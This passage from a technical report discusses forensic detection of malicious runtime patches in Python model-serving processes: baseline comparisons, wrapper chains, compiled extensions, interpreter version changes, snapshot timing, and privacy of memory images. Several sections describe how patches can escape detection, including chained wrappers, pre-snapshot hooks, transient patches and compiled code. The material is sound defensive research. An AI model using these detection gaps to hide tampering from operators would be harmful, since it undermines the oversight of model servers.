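The comparison depends on which packages are installed in the first step. If the clean copy includes the same compromised package as the service, it may apply the same patch when it starts, in which case the lists will match and the comparison won't reveal the patch.

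An earlier snapshot of the service is a convenient baseline, but comparing against it reveals only what has changed since. The comparison can help find a patch that someone later installed through a debugger, but not one that a startup hook or model file made before the first snapshot, because both snapshots will contain it.

Operators can also compare a service's worker processes with each other. A patch in only one of eight workers should be easy to find this way, but the workers will all match if the operating system copied them from a patched parent.

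An investigator can also compile the library's source files with the same version of Python and compare the result with the functions in memory. This doesn't require a second running service, but it will report every legitimate patch as a difference. Some packages also lack source code. *Beyond Source* (2026), a study of compiled Python files on PyPI, found 228,578 of them, including 28,193 with no matching source file in the same package. It found that tools that account for the Python version can generally analyse such files, so an investigator could use a trusted compiled file as the baseline instead.

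### Legitimate patches

If the clean copy runs without the service's monitoring tools, every function those tools wrap will look suspicious. The wrappers that Ali and Case use in ModelShield would also look suspicious.

Even if the outermost wrapper is expected, it may call a malicious one. If a malicious package wraps a function and a tracing tool then wraps the result, the function's name in the library will refer to the expected tracing wrapper in both processes. To find the difference, the investigator has to follow each wrapper's reference to the function it calls until they reach the original. Wrappers usually keep this reference in a variable from an enclosing function or in a global variable, both of which are in the snapshot.

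An approved package can also change its patches when it is updated, and any package can use a name such as `traced_load`. A list of permitted wrappers should therefore include the version and a hash of each one.

### Compiled extensions

If someone rebinds `math.sin` to a Python wrapper, an investigator can notice that a compiled function has become an ordinary Python one. Changes inside the compiled code are much harder to find because it has no Python instructions to compare. Comparing instructions would therefore miss a malicious extension like the one in (A)iSpy.

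To check compiled code, an investigator would have to compare the machine instructions in memory with those in a trusted copy of the library file. The memory snapshot may lack some of these instructions. Velociraptor (2025), the project behind a computer forensics tool, explains that operating systems read parts of a program from disk only when needed, so programs recovered from memory images often lack many pages of code.

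Ali and colleagues also warn that malware packaged with Nuitka or Cython, which can compile Python code, may be harder for their plugins to analyse. This gap in analysing compiled code is especially serious for model servers, because PyTorch does most of its calculations in compiled code.

### Changes between Python versions

The plugins need an exact description of how the interpreter arranges its data in memory, which changes between Python versions. In Python 3.8, for example, the garbage collector's data is directly in `_PyRuntime`, whereas in 3.11 a tool has to go through the record of the main interpreter. Python 3.11 also changed the frames that make up a call stack. Ali and colleagues say that their plugins adapt to the version they find, but they report accuracy only for 3.8.10. Python 3.8, the version used in the malware tests, stopped receiving security fixes in 2024.

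Eckardt (2026), in *Python Object Introspection*, extended another tool, the profiler py-spy, to follow the garbage collector's linked lists from outside a process. Py-spy already had definitions for Python 2.7 to 3.14. Eckardt found that the lists had the same layout from 3.9 to 3.13 and changed slightly in 3.14. A larger obstacle is the free-threaded build of Python, which lets several threads run Python code at once and doesn't use these lists.

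Similar tools for Android have stopped working for this sort of reason. *Assessing the Forensic Viability of Android Memory Analysis Across Production Builds* (2026) gives the example of DroidScraper, which recovered about 90% of live objects on Android 8 and 9 but relied on a symbol that is missing from the Android 15 system library.

Instructions are also harder to compare since Python 3.11, which replaces some of a function's instructions in memory with faster ones suited to the data the function has handled. Two clean processes that have answered different requests can therefore contain different instructions for the same function. A comparison tool has to convert the instructions back to their original form before it calculates a hash, or it will report many of the most frequently called functions as altered.

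### Patches removed before the snapshot

If someone restores the original function before an investigator copies the memory, the module's dictionary will look normal. Other parts of the process may still contain evidence, such as a module that imported the wrapper by name.

Ali and colleagues' experiment with GonnaCry shows how much the timing of a memory snapshot can matter. They took snapshots while the malware was encrypting its first file, while it was encrypting its second, and after it had finished. The second snapshot contained the keys for both files. By the third, the malware had cleared its lists of keys and made Python free the memory, but the plugins could still recover the most recent file's key from a variable left on the call stack.

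Restarting a suspect service removes the patch and most of the evidence. If the restart can wait, the operator should first disconnect the service from its users and copy its memory.

A series of snapshots is more likely than a single one to catch a temporary patch. In *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction*, Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues (2026) present a system that takes repeated snapshots of a container, the isolated environment in which many services run. After the first full copy, it saves only the pages of memory that have changed. Each snapshot includes a hash of the previous one, so an investigator can tell if somebody later altered a snapshot.

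A security alert triggers the system to take frequent snapshots. This suits an attack that makes an unusual network connection, but a patch that only alters a model's scores might never cause an alert.

Shaktawat (2026) also points out in *Memory Tracking in forensic checkpointing* that developers designed this way of tracking changed memory for moving running programs between machines, which requires only the correct final state. An investigator also needs to know what happened between snapshots. If someone installs and removes a patch in that time, the dictionary entry will look normal in both snapshots.

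### Copying a model server's memory

A server for large models may have hundreds of gigabytes of memory, compared with 4 GB in the malware tests. According to Velociraptor, large images are difficult to store and send over a network. They also take longer to copy, and memory changes in the meantime. Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues (2025) explain that investigators usually copy memory while the computer is running, which leaves many inconsistencies in the copy. For example, a module's dictionary might come from before a patch and the function objects from after it, or a linked list might lead to memory that Python has since reused.

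Copying only the serving process avoids some of these problems. According to Eckardt, the operating system freezes the process's threads during the copy, so all the contents come from the same moment. But the service can't answer requests while it is frozen, and the copy may still be very large if the model's weights are in main memory. If only a snapshot of the whole computer exists, Eckardt's Volatility plugins can extract a single process from it.

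Any of these copies may contain a lot of private data. When Eckardt listed all the dictionaries in a Bitcoin wallet program, the output ran to 16,695 lines and included transactions and network addresses. A model server's memory could contain users' prompts and documents, the service's credentials, and the model itself. *Exploring Runtime Evolution in Android* (2025) mentions AiP, a system that recovers deep-learning models from memory images and gets them running again.

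An operator should therefore protect a snapshot at least as carefully as the server it came from. Encryption would help, but Stoyanov and colleagues found that existing container tools leave it to the user and that simple methods are too slow for large snapshots.

For a routine check, it may be better not to make a full copy of the memory. Py-spy can read a live process's memory from outside. A similar tool could read only the functions and their code, calculate the hashes on the server and save a list that contains no prompts or weights. Eckardt's extension displays the values of objects and MEM-SBOM lists packages, so someone would still have to write the code that compares functions.
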